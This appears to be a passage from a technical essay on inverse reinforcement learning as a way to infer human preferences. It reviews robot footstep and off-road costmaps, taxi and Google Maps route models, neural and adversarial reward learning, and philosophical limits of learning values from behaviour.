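The same method can choose footsteps. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues steered LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, over rocky terrain and used LEARCH to learn a cost for each possible foothold, based on the shape of the ground, how far the leg would have to stretch and how stable the robot would be afterwards. For each step, the program compared 961 footholds and chose the one with the lowest cost. Its predicted steps favoured stable cracks in the rock, as the human's steps had. This version looked only one step ahead, so the result shows that the program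 had learned what makes a good foothold but is little evidence that it could plan a long walk. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, cites later work that trained a walking robot's footstep planner in the same way to cross very rough ground.

Later off-road researchers replaced the simple regressions with deep neural networks, partly to avoid designing features by hand. Song (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Ground Navigation*, applied this approach to aerial and satellite data. Deep networks brought a new problem, because they can be confidently wrong about ground unlike anything in their training data. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) set out to address this in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*. Researchers had also rarely tested such networks by letting them drive a real vehicle.

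Triest and colleagues trained cost functions that also estimate their own uncertainty. They report that the planner reproduced expert routes more closely, and they also tested the vehicle in difficult off-road situations. Changing its tolerance for risk changed its behaviour, especially on slopes and in tall grass. For example, if the network's cost estimates for a patch of tall grass range from 1 to 9 and a detour has a cost of 6, a planner that uses the middle of the range, 5, will drive through the grass, while one that uses the top will take the detour. The expert's driving helps to set the range, but someone still has to decide how cautious the vehicle should be.

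## Taxi routes and the prediction of drivers' choices

Crusher's engineers used human driving as a guide to good routes. An overlapping group at Carnegie Mellon wanted to forecast the routes people would actually take. In 2008 it published a method called maximum entropy IRL and tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Of the early demonstrations, this one offers the best evidence that IRL can predict people's choices, and the drivers were doing their ordinary work rather than performing a task for researchers.

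### Drivers who disagree

Many drivers do not take the fastest route. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites studies in which only 40 to 60% of travellers took the fastest route, even after allowing for congestion.

Drivers also disagree with one another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, asked 21 students which routes they would take between familiar places. For the trip they knew best, the students chose from seven routes under each of six conditions, which included rush hour, midnight and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes in any condition, and only six students chose the same route in all six. Four commercial route planners recommended three different routes for the same trip.

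Maximum margin planning, the method behind Crusher's learned costs, has trouble when drivers choose different routes between the same two points. If one driver takes the bridge and another takes the tunnel, no set of costs can make each route's total lower than the other's by a margin. The 2004 apprenticeship algorithm can reproduce such behaviour by mixing policies, but many mixtures fit equally well, and the algorithm has no principled way to choose between them.

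### The least committed forecast

Ziebart and colleagues keep the 2004 requirement that the program's feature totals match the demonstrators' on average, and add a rule for choosing among the forecasts that meet it. The cabbie paper explains why this rule is necessary. Suppose a driver covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A program could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached 136 miles and 12 crossings.

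The rule is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a forecast spreads probability over the possible routes. If nothing is known about three routes, the highest-entropy forecast gives each a probability of one third. Choosing the highest-entropy forecast that matches the drivers' totals means favoring some routes over others only as much as the totals require.

Let f(r) be the feature totals of route r, and f̃ the average totals of the drivers. The program looks for probabilities P(r) that maximise

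−Σ P(r) log P(r)

subject to Σ P(r) f(r) = f̃ and Σ P(r) = 1. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. If w is the list of multipliers for the features, setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

log P(r) = w · f(r) + constant

and therefore

P(r) = exp(w · f(r)) / Z = exp(−cost(r)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all routes. The expression w · f(r) has the same form as the reward in the earlier methods, so the multipliers serve as reward weights, and a route's cost is the negative of its reward.

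For three routes with costs of 10, 11 and 13, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Route | Cost | exp(−cost) relative to the cheapest route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.000 | 71% |
| B | 11 | 0.368 | 26% |
| C | 13 | 0.050 | 4% |

The forecast depends only on the differences between costs, so costs of 110, 111 and 113 would give the same result. Doubling the costs to 20, 22 and 26 would raise route A's share to 88%. Rescaling a reward leaves the best route unchanged but changes how often the model predicts drivers will take it. The size of the costs therefore reflects both how much drivers mind something and how consistently they choose.

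To find the weights, the program maximises the probability of the routes that drivers took. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones:

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(r) f(r)

Suppose routes A, B and C contain 4, 2 and 0 miles of interstate. With the probabilities in the table, the model's expected interstate distance is about 3.3 miles per trip. If real drivers average 3.0, the gradient for interstate miles is −0.3, so the program lowers their reward. If nothing else changes, it stops when the reward for each interstate mile has fallen by about 0.25. The three routes then have probabilities of 58%, 35% and 8%, and the expected interstate distance is 3.0 miles.

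### Why imperfect drivers no longer break the method

This model gives every route some probability, so it treats a driver's choice of route C as unlikely but not impossible. Her trip shifts the weights a little, whereas it would contradict them if the program assumed that she always took the route the weights rate best. Because turns on a road network have predictable results, the likelihood also has no false peaks where the program could get stuck on an inferior set of weights. All of this assumes that drivers stray from the best-rated route in the pattern the formula describes.

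Earlier probabilistic methods applied a similar exponential rule to each turn instead of to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. A turn-by-turn model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, the branches come in a different order and the probabilities change. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

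A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination. To give each road segment a weight, it multiplies exp(−cost) for each possible next move by the weight of the segment that move leads to, then adds up the products. The probability of each move is its product divided by that sum. Transport economists use much the same calculation. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that it also underlies recursive logit, a model of route choice published in 2013.

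After training, the expected and observed totals match, so the 2004 guarantee applies again. As before, this match is not evidence that the weights are the drivers' own.

### The Pittsburgh taxi data

The 25 drivers worked for Yellow Cab and had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years. GPS devices recorded their positions every 6 to 10 seconds for about three months, covering more than 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving. The map contained over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them.

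The researchers first turned these recordings into trips. They worked out which roads each taxi had used with a particle filter, which simulates many possible vehicles and keeps those that best fit the GPS readings. They then split the recordings wherever a taxi had stayed slow or still for long enough. The ends of taxi trips are hard to identify because a stop to let out a passenger can look like a long red light. They got about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular.

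The first of the two 2008 papers describes a route with 22 features, which are the miles driven by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The cabbie paper adds accidents, congestion and closures from a traffic service that the researchers checked every 15 minutes, and lets costs vary by time of day and between weekdays and weekends. It also gives every road segment its own cost, to account for anything the other features miss. A penalty on large weights keeps the program from memorising the training trips.

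Every trip contributes to one set of weights for the whole group, even though the student survey had shown how much individuals differ. The weights describe an average taxi driver and may not match any actual driver.

### Turns, routes and destinations

Ziebart and colleagues hoped to recommend routes as well as predict them, but found recommendations hard to evaluate. They tested predictions instead, training the model on 80% of the trips and testing it on the rest. The table compares their model with the best simpler method on each task.

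| Task | Measure | Best simpler method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn, destination known | Correct predictions | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Whole route, destination known | Average share of distance matched | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| Whole route, destination known | Routes matched over at least 90% of their distance | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Destination, after 10% of the trip | Error | 7.7 km | 6.7 km |
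| Destination, after 60% of the trip | Error | 4.5 km | 4.7 km |
| Destination, after 90% of the trip | Error | 3.7 km | 3.1 km |

The best simpler method for predicting turns was a Markov model, which looks up what drivers did before at the same junction after arriving by the same roads. When the researchers added the exact destination to such a model, dividing the map into four million possible destinations, its accuracy fell to 59.3% because the data included too few trips to each one. The IRL model could use the exact destination because it learned how strongly drivers preferred or avoided each kind of road, then used those preferences to plan routes. This is an advantage of inferring preferences over tabulating actions.

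For whole routes, the best of the simpler methods was to predict the fastest route. Predicting a whole route is harder than predicting turns one at a time, because the turn test puts the model back on the driver's actual route after every mistake. The turn test covered 55,725 turns. If they came from the same 1,881 trips as the destination test, each trip had about 30 turns, and a model that predicts 93.2% of turns correctly makes about two mistakes per trip.

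The first paper compared maximum entropy IRL with its closest alternatives on the same trips, using only the 22 features and training on 20% of the data. Maximum entropy IRL matched 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.7% for the best turn-by-turn model, 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for the fastest route. These differences are statistically significant, but the choice of IRL method matters less than the cabbie paper's higher scores might suggest. That paper added traffic conditions and costs for individual roads while also training on four times the share of data, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to its better results on whole routes.

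### What a cost on a road stands for

Ziebart and colleagues write that their model captures "the reasons for actions rather than the actions themselves". It does so in the sense that a cost on local streets explains many different turns, but it doesn't explain why drivers avoid those streets. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit when they say that the model doesn't understand stress and only learns to imitate a driver's avoidance of stressful roads.

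Suppose the model learns that drivers go out of their way to use an interstate. One driver may do this to save time, another out of habit, a third to earn a higher fare, and a fourth to avoid a neighbourhood they fear on the direct route. The passenger may also have asked for it. The recordings are the same in every case, so the model gives all these drivers the same cost. But they would react differently if the city raised the speed limit on local streets, the company introduced fixed fares, or the neighbourhood became safer. After such a change, the model could be wrong about most of them, even if it had predicted all their earlier routes correctly.

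The papers express costs in seconds, which can also mislead, because this is only a scale that the researchers set by assuming that a taxi on an interstate travels at 65 miles per hour. The model in the first paper also adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short ones. Drivers presumably don't care how a mapmaker divides up a road, so the penalty probably stands for junctions, stop signs or the effort of remembering a complicated route.

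Some of the ambiguity comes from the features themselves. In an example trip in the cabbie paper, the miles by road type, by speed category and by number of lanes each add up to 5.6, because each set of categories covers the whole trip. If the program added one point per mile to every road type and subtracted one from every speed category, every route's score would stay the same, and so would the forecasts. No one could therefore tell from the weights how much of a mile's score came from the type of road and how much from its speed.

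### Destinations and whole days

For predicting turns and routes, the researchers gave the model the trip's destination. For the third task, the model inferred the destination from the first part of the route using Bayes' rule, which combines how likely that part of the route would be for each destination with how likely the destination was beforehand.

Suppose a taxi driver is equally likely to be going to the east or the west side of town, and the trip to either has a cost of 10. She drives west for 3 units, which leaves 7 to the west side and 13 to the east side. If only the lowest-cost onward routes count, her trip has a total cost of 10 if she is going west and 16 if she is going east. The western destination is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times more likely.

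The inferred destination is a goal, but one that lasts only until the end of the trip. The model does not represent why anyone wants to go there. The passenger usually chooses a taxi's destination, so the program learns how the driver carries out someone else's wishes.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also used the method to predict how 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey spent a day, divided into 18 broad kinds of activity. They measured success by the average number of bits needed to record a person's day, with fewer bits meaning better predictions. Their model needed 118.3 bits, compared with 122.6 for a simple model in which each activity depends only on the one before.

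That is an improvement of 3.5%, and their model also had the advantage of using the time of day and personal details such as age and gender. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. They also point out that the length of an activity matters, an obstacle that did not arise with roads. Someone may brush their teeth for about 90 seconds, give or take 15, but models of this kind tend to treat the shortest durations as the most likely.

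### Neural networks and Shanghai taxis

Later researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, used GPS data from 10,609 Shanghai taxis over six days in 2015. They kept only trips with a passenger on board, and dropped those of fewer than 15 road links because about 80% of these short trips followed the shortest path. This left 24,470 trips on a network of 712 links.

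Their method trains two networks against each other. One generates routes, and the other learns a reward as it is trained to distinguish the generated routes from real ones. The reward for a turn can depend on the destination, whereas the Pittsburgh model assigns a road the same reward wherever the driver is going. The new method predicted routes significantly better than the standard models used in transport planning, and it also did best on trips to destinations absent from the training data.

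Zhao and Liang also trained a network to copy drivers' turns without inferring any reward. On new destinations, it did much worse than IRL with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000. Inferring a reward therefore helped when data was limited. But since a program that infers no reward can predict about as well with enough data, accurate predictions alone cannot show that a program has found what drivers want.

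The models also differed in which feature mattered most. In the new model, the distance remaining to the destination had the most influence on the reward. In recursive logit, the most important feature was whether a road was a "living street", which often has a low speed limit. Zhao and Liang suggest that this feature may reflect the time lost to slow travel. The comparison is imperfect because the models had different inputs. The importance of remaining distance is also partly a result of the training method, because without features describing the way to the destination, the generated routes often looped and never arrived.

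They also closed one road in the network and used each model to generate new routes. The new model's routes looked sensible, but without recordings of what drivers did after a real closure, the experiment could not show whether they were right.

### Google Maps

The largest of these studies is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023). Its road network had about 200 million states, and its training data covered 110 million trips, with car trips averaging 13 minutes. The final model had 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor to train.

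The choice to learn rewards instead of copying drivers' turns was largely practical. A program can compute the reward of every road once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

Their algorithm combines the two approaches from Carnegie Mellon. For the first few steps it spreads probability over all routes, as maximum entropy IRL does, then assumes the driver takes the single best route, as maximum margin planning does. Switching after ten steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL alone. They suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest.

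The paper reports that its predicted routes matched the driver's exactly 15.9% more often for cars worldwide, and 24.1% more often for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the areas tested, than those of a system that used travel times and hand-tuned penalties. For cars, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, so the predicted route still differed from the driver's on about half of trips. Exact matching is a strict test when an average trip has about 100 road segments, and drivers may have liked some of the mismatched routes just as much as their own.

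Results for cars in nine cities and towns show where the improvement came from.

| Source of the costs | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL, neural network and a separate reward for every road | 50.3% |

More than half of the gain over the hand-tuned system came from the last step, which added nearly all of the 360 million parameters. A separate reward for one road shows that drivers use it more or less than its features would suggest, but not why. Barnes and colleagues found that these rewards tended to reveal errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The program learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the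 mistaken penalty. This improved the routes, although drivers had no special preference for that segment.

The data also came from people using the app's navigation mode. When a driver follows the directions, her route reflects the app's route choices as well as her own preferences. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, despite careful cleaning, their model will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

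### More trips or different conditions

Data from more drivers and roads makes the estimated rewards more precise and covers more of the trade-offs people make, such as those involving hills or poor surfaces. But if several rewards fit every trip equally well, as in the example of the driver and her bridge, even a hundred million trips cannot distinguish between them unless conditions change.

A large dataset contains many such changes, including closures, roadworks and unusual traffic. To learn from them, a program needs data on the conditions each driver faced at the time. Barnes and colleagues used fixed predictions of travel time for engineering reasons, so their model could not distinguish a driver avoiding a traffic jam from one who disliked the road. The Pittsburgh study had far fewer trips but included traffic reports. These reports made its data better suited to separating rival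 explanations, although the researchers used them only to improve their predictions.

Tran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review, finding good evidence that these methods work on large networks but only limited evidence about real interventions and about transfer from one network to another. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not credibly predict what people will do after a new toll or a road closure. The Google results also give some reason for caution about transfer, since a model trained in one region predicted routes less well in others. This may be because drivers in different places want different things, or because the same features mean different things on different maps.

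Recent work also shows how much researchers still have to assume. Kim and colleagues estimate costs for individual trips, taking account of the traveller and the traffic. Because many sets of costs lead to the same shortest path, they add a penalty that keeps the costs close to average travel times. The penalty is a reasonable way to get a single answer, but it would make the learned costs resemble travel times even for a driver who did not care about time.

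*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses maximum entropy IRL to learn how pairs of people drive small vehicles next to each other. It tests the learned weights on pairs not in the training data, which is a stricter test than the taxi studies used. On a scale where 1 is the best option and 0.5 is chance, the drivers' actual choices ranked at 0.898 on average. This is good evidence that some preferences carry over to new people, but each choice covered only the next three seconds.

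A more basic doubt is whether drivers have fixed preferences to find. *Preference-Centric Route Recommendation* (2025) argues that any fixed utility function ranks the available routes, but that drivers may have no such ranking when their preferences are vague and depend on context. The students who changed routes after snow could have had a stable dislike of icy hills, which a better model could learn, or they could have been deciding anew each time. In the second case, more data would improve predictions of their choices without revealing a settled preference.

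For value learning, scale has so far mostly improved prediction. The trips contain information about how people trade time against other things on the road, and better records of traffic, tolls and closures could make that information easier to interpret. They contain much less about why people travel, because all these route models take the destination as given or guess it from a trip already under way.

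## Hand-chosen reward features and attempts to learn them

The Pittsburgh taxi model could learn how strongly drivers avoided local streets because its engineers had given it a feature for road type. When the reward is a weighted sum, it can depend only on the features the engineers list. The demonstrations determine the relative weights of those features, which set trade-offs such as how many extra miles of interstate a driver will accept to avoid a left turn. With 22 features, there are 21 relative weights to learn, leaving aside the overall scale.

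| Demonstration | What the reward could depend on | Something it could not express |
|---|---|---|
| Highway simulator | Lane or verge, distance to the nearest car in the lane | A dislike of frequent lane changes |
| Helicopter, 2006 | Errors relative to a set path, control inputs | Whether the path was worth flying |
| Crusher | Properties of each patch of ground | The purpose of the journey |
| Taxis, first 2008 model | Miles by road type, speed and lanes, and turns | Fear of a neighbourhood |

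Some hand-chosen feature lists nearly state the goal. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions a robot that learned to swing a ball into a cup with the help of a feature indicating success, and a table tennis study with a feature for the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow. Someone who knew table tennis had already worked out that the elbow matters, so the demonstrations were needed only to learn how much.

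A good list of features lets a program learn a reward from a few demonstrations and apply it in any new place that has the same features. Problems arise when the list leaves out something people care about.

### The school road

Suppose that the true penalty drivers assign to a trip is its length in minutes, plus 5 for passing a school. In the recorded trips, every road past a school has one lane, and no other road does. A model given only minutes and lanes will add the 5 for one-lane roads instead. It will then perfectly predict every recorded trip and any trips on the same roads that the researchers held back for testing.

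Then the city builds a wide road past a school. It takes 6 minutes, and a wide alternative with no school takes 8.

| | New road past the school | Alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' true cost | 6 + 5 = 11 | 8 | Alternative |
| Model's cost | 6 | 8 | New road |

Adding schools to the list would let the model express the right cost, but the old trips would not be enough to identify it, because any split of the 5 between schools and single lanes fits them equally well. A penalty on large weights would favour an even split, 2.5 on each. The new road would then cost 8.5 and the model would correctly avoid it, though only by luck. If the city instead built a 6-minute, one-lane road with no school, the model would also give it a cost of 8.5 and avoid it, while the drivers would use it.

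### Neural networks in place of the list

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Their training rule extends the one behind the taxi model:

gradient = Σ over states (observed visits − expected visits) × ∂r/∂θ

Here r is the network's reward for a state and θ is the set of the network's internal weights. The first factor compares observed and expected behaviour, as in the taxi model, but does so for each state. Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, computes the second factor, the effect of each weight in θ on the reward.

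One of their tests used a grid of squares randomly coloured red or blue. The true reward of a square was positive if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this, because the reward has to rise with the fourth blue square and fall with the fifth. The network accurately reconstructed the reward from 128 demonstrations.

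Those experiments still gave the network the colours of the neighbouring squares as ready-made features. In a further test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave it only the contents of each square, so it had to learn that the neighbours mattered. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached its level with the ready-made features.

These conditions were favourable because the demonstrator was a program that made 30% of its moves at random and otherwise followed the best policy. The researchers also scattered the colours at random, so no irrelevant colour reliably accompanied the one that mattered, whereas single lanes did accompany schools in the earlier example. Later researchers applied neural-network rewards to real off-road driving and to Google Maps.

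Finn and colleagues tried the idea on a real robot arm, in work that MIRI's 2016 agenda cited alongside the helicopter. People guided the arm by hand through two tasks, placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another, with 25 to 30 demonstrations of each. The researchers had tried writing a cost function for the plate task themselves, but it made the arm move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

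Maximum entropy IRL compares the demonstrations with all the other movements the robot could have made. An arm has far too many possible movements to list, and the program isn't given the physics in advance. Guided cost learning therefore uses the robot's practice attempts as a sample of those movements. After each batch of attempts, the program updates the cost function so that the demonstrations have a lower cost than the attempts, improves the robot's policy under the new cost function, and collects another batch.

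The robot placed the plate successfully every time, including when the researchers used the finished cost function to train new policies for other positions in the rack. Pouring almonds was harder. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it practised with a new cup position while the program was still learning the cost function, but only 34% of the time when the researchers used a finished cost function to train a new policy. Finn and colleagues say that the cost functions for complex skills tended to explain the demonstrations "only locally", and that one can simply keep the policy and discard the cost function. That is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds, but the result is discouraging as evidence for value learning, because the robot could do the task without a reward that transferred well.

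The researchers still supplied parts of the goal. For the plate, the network's input was the gripper's position and speed relative to the target slot, so it did not have to learn that the slot mattered. Training also favoured costs that fell steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks that end in a target state but would be wrong for patrolling a building. When the researchers tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, they found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

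### Rewards that survive a change in the environment

One reason that learned rewards transfer badly has nothing to do with missing features. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. Take any reward r and any function Φ that gives each state a number, and form

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

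where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. In the long run the added terms cancel, except for the number attached to the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The new reward therefore has the same best policies as the old one. This is the freedom that Cao and colleagues found, one number for each state.

The freedom becomes dangerous when a program includes the added terms in a reward for actions. In a maze where the way to the goal leads left around a wall, a bonus for going left explains the agent's behaviour just as well as a reward for reaching the goal. If someone moves the wall so that only the right-hand way is open, the bonus sends the agent into the wall.

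Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains two networks against each other, as the Shanghai taxi study later did. To make the reward transferable, they let it depend only on the state and add a separate term to absorb Φ. This leaves one unknown reward per state instead of one for every action in every state. They prove that the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment's states are suitably connected.

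They tested this in simulation, using programs trained on a known reward as demonstrators. In small random worlds of 16 states, the restricted version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could depend on actions did not, and in a changed world it did little better than moving at random. In a maze with a shifted wall, only the restricted version reached the goal consistently.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs, then trained it afresh on the learned reward. It turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one that reused an imitated policy scored −58.8. The learned reward captured something about moving forwards, not just how a healthy ant moves its legs, though it led to much less progress than the true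 reward.

This is better evidence of reward recovery and transfer than the early demonstrations, but only for changes like new walls or legs, where the goal stays tied to the same measurements. AIRL would not have helped on the school road. A cost of 5 on one-lane roads satisfies AIRL's restriction because it depends only on the state, and it equals the true cost on every road in the training data. AIRL's guarantee covers new ways of moving between the same states, but the wide road past the school is a new state.

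The restriction can also reduce performance. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840 when the environment stayed the same.

### Learned rewards on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the self-driving company Motional used a learned reward to choose a car's movements in dense city traffic. Hand-written software first proposes between 50 and 150 short paths along the planned route. A safety filter then rejects any path on which the car could not drive for one second, brake firmly, and still keep 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard. Finally, a neural network trained by maximum entropy IRL on about 556 hours of expert driving scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the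 highest-scoring one.

The network has about 88,700 adjustable numbers, but its inputs are six features that the engineers designed: time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the harshest change in acceleration, the strongest sideways acceleration, consistency with the car's recent motion, and compliance with the speed limit. The network can learn more complex combinations of these features than a weighted sum can express, but its performance still depends heavily on which features it is given. When the researchers removed time to collision and retrained the network, its collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

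On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter and for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Most of the interruptions came at places where the safety driver had to take over, such as construction zones and bus stops. The driver also took over twice because of undesirable behaviour, both times without the filter. In simulation, the learned system stayed much closer to what the human driver had done than a standard hand-written formula for following traffic did, with an error of 2.4 against 4.5 on a measure that combines position and heading.

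Under 20 miles of driving is too little to establish how safe the system is, but it does show that a learned reward can handle heavy traffic well enough to be useful. The researchers wanted the car to learn how to follow other vehicles, so they removed lane changes from the data, and the route and lane came from a map. The network therefore learned only how a considerate driver speeds up, slows down and keeps a distance.

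### More rewards that fit the same behaviour

Neural networks have solved only part of the problem that hand-chosen features posed in 2008. A short list of features can exclude the true reward, as minutes and lanes did on the school road, and no amount of data will fix that. A network with a fuller description of the road can at least represent the true reward, and the red and blue squares show that it may find that reward when the data is varied enough.

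A network that can represent more rewards can also get the reward wrong in more ways. Given aerial photographs of the town, it could put the 5 on narrow roads, playgrounds, zebra crossings or the markings outside school gates. If these all coincided in the town, each would fit the recorded trips equally well, and the choice would depend on details of the training, such as the network's starting weights. The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", and Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) write in *Masked IRL* that networks working from unprocessed states need large numbers of demonstrations to avoid relying on coincidences.

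Wulfmeier and colleagues expected the need for extra data to be less of a problem once robots gathered their own data. This is plausible only for coincidences in the data that differ from place to place.

The hand-made list, though flawed, contained engineers' knowledge of what drivers care about. For example, engineers would never have included road markings as something drivers care about for their own sake. If engineers give up the list, they have to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

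### Features from language and vision models

Since 2025, several groups have used large models trained on text and images to identify which features matter. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the program describes the scene with 19 numbers. A user demonstrates a movement and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the program randomly changes the others and penalises the reward network if its output changes.

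For vague instructions such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the user was avoiding. Its interpretations included the right one 76.4% of the time. In simulation, the method needed on average 4.7 times less data than an earlier one that used language only as an additional input. On a real robot arm, the gap between the movements it chose and the best ones available was 44.8% smaller.

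This deals with the school road, because a driver can just say that she avoids schools. But the answer then comes from her words and a language model's general knowledge, and her driving contributes only the number 5. The engineers also still chose the 19 numbers, so if the user had been trying not to wake a cat on the table, no instruction could have given the reward network the cat's location.

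*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as a computer program. The model reads states from expert and random behaviour, drafts code meant to score the expert's states higher, and revises the code when shown states that the code scored wrongly. The best version is used to train an agent, whose attempts then serve as new counterexamples. On a simulated ant, agents trained this way scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, compared with 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward.

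Code has the advantage that people can read it. An engineer who found a line adding 5 for single lanes might well ask why drivers would mind them, but nobody could spot such a rule by reading 88,700 unlabelled numbers. The method still selects code by how well it separates expert behaviour from the rest, so a rule that fits by coincidence will remain until someone notices it.

*CREStE* (2025) trains a navigation reward on visual features that a network has already learned. An operator then marks bad alternative routes, and the program retrains on these and the demonstrations. In the school road example, an operator could mark the new wide road as a bad choice before any driver had faced it. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) moves further from IRL. It uses supervised learning to train a small network that predicts rewards from the outputs of existing vision and language models.

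All of these methods make learned rewards more practical by adding evidence that a record of behaviour does not contain. Their success therefore does little to show that behaviour alone would have been enough.

### Values inferred from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that no set of demonstrations could cover everything people value. For example, he has never fled from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would not want to find one there. People easily predict such preferences, even for strangers, because they know a scorpion threatens other things everyone cares about, such as health. He concludes that machines should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

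In his account, an outcome's value is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other valued outcomes. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. Suppose flu is worth −50 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 50 = 6, even if she does not value it in itself. If she learned she was already immune, its value would fall to zero.

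A utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed this structure because they habitually describe people with such functions. A program that watched her might assign a reward of 6 to being vaccinated and keep booking injections after she had become immune. A cost for passing schools, like the taxi model's costs, also leaves out the motive, which might be fear of hitting a child or dislike of the queues at the gate. The model would therefore still apply the cost of 5 during the summer holidays.

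De Font-Reaulx's criticism of IRL is somewhat too strong. An IRL program normally has a model of what actions lead to, so if that model includes flu, the program can place the reward on staying healthy and work out the value of the vaccine by planning. He grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. But Miriam's visit to the clinic fits a reward for getting the vaccine as well as a reward for staying healthy, and engineers seldom include later consequences such as flu in the model.

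He offers a formula and an argument but no experiment, and the approach needs a lot of information. The program must know what Miriam believes about vaccines as well as what she wants. It must also get her basic values right, because any errors in them will carry over to every value it derives. Such errors hardly matter in the scorpion example, where almost any plausible set of basic values gives the same answer, but they matter more on the school road. A program that attributed the drivers' detour to the queues would send drivers past the gate once the queues had gone, even if children were still crossing.

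## Expert demonstrators and the assumption of near-optimal choice

Every IRL program assumes some link between what a person wants and what she does. Usually it assumes that she takes the best action available or, as in the taxi model, takes better actions more often than worse ones. Early researchers could rely on this assumption because they chose whose behaviour to learn from, but it is much less clear whom they should choose when the goal is to learn human values.

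### What choosing an expert supplies

The Stanford group knew their pilot could fly good aerobatics before any program analysed his flights. Judging a roll is much easier than specifying one, so people who could not write down the right path could still recognise an expert and discard about half of his flights as not good enough.

The choice of demonstrator gives a program information about the goal that the recordings do not contain. If the same recordings had come from a beginner, the engineers would have had no good reason to treat them as nearly optimal.

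The taxi study is a partial exception, because the researchers did not pick drivers for their skill. But most of the drivers had years of experience, and the researchers discarded circular trips, which are hard to explain as efficient routes to their end points. Discarding them made the remaining behaviour look closer to optimal.

### Who would demonstrate human values

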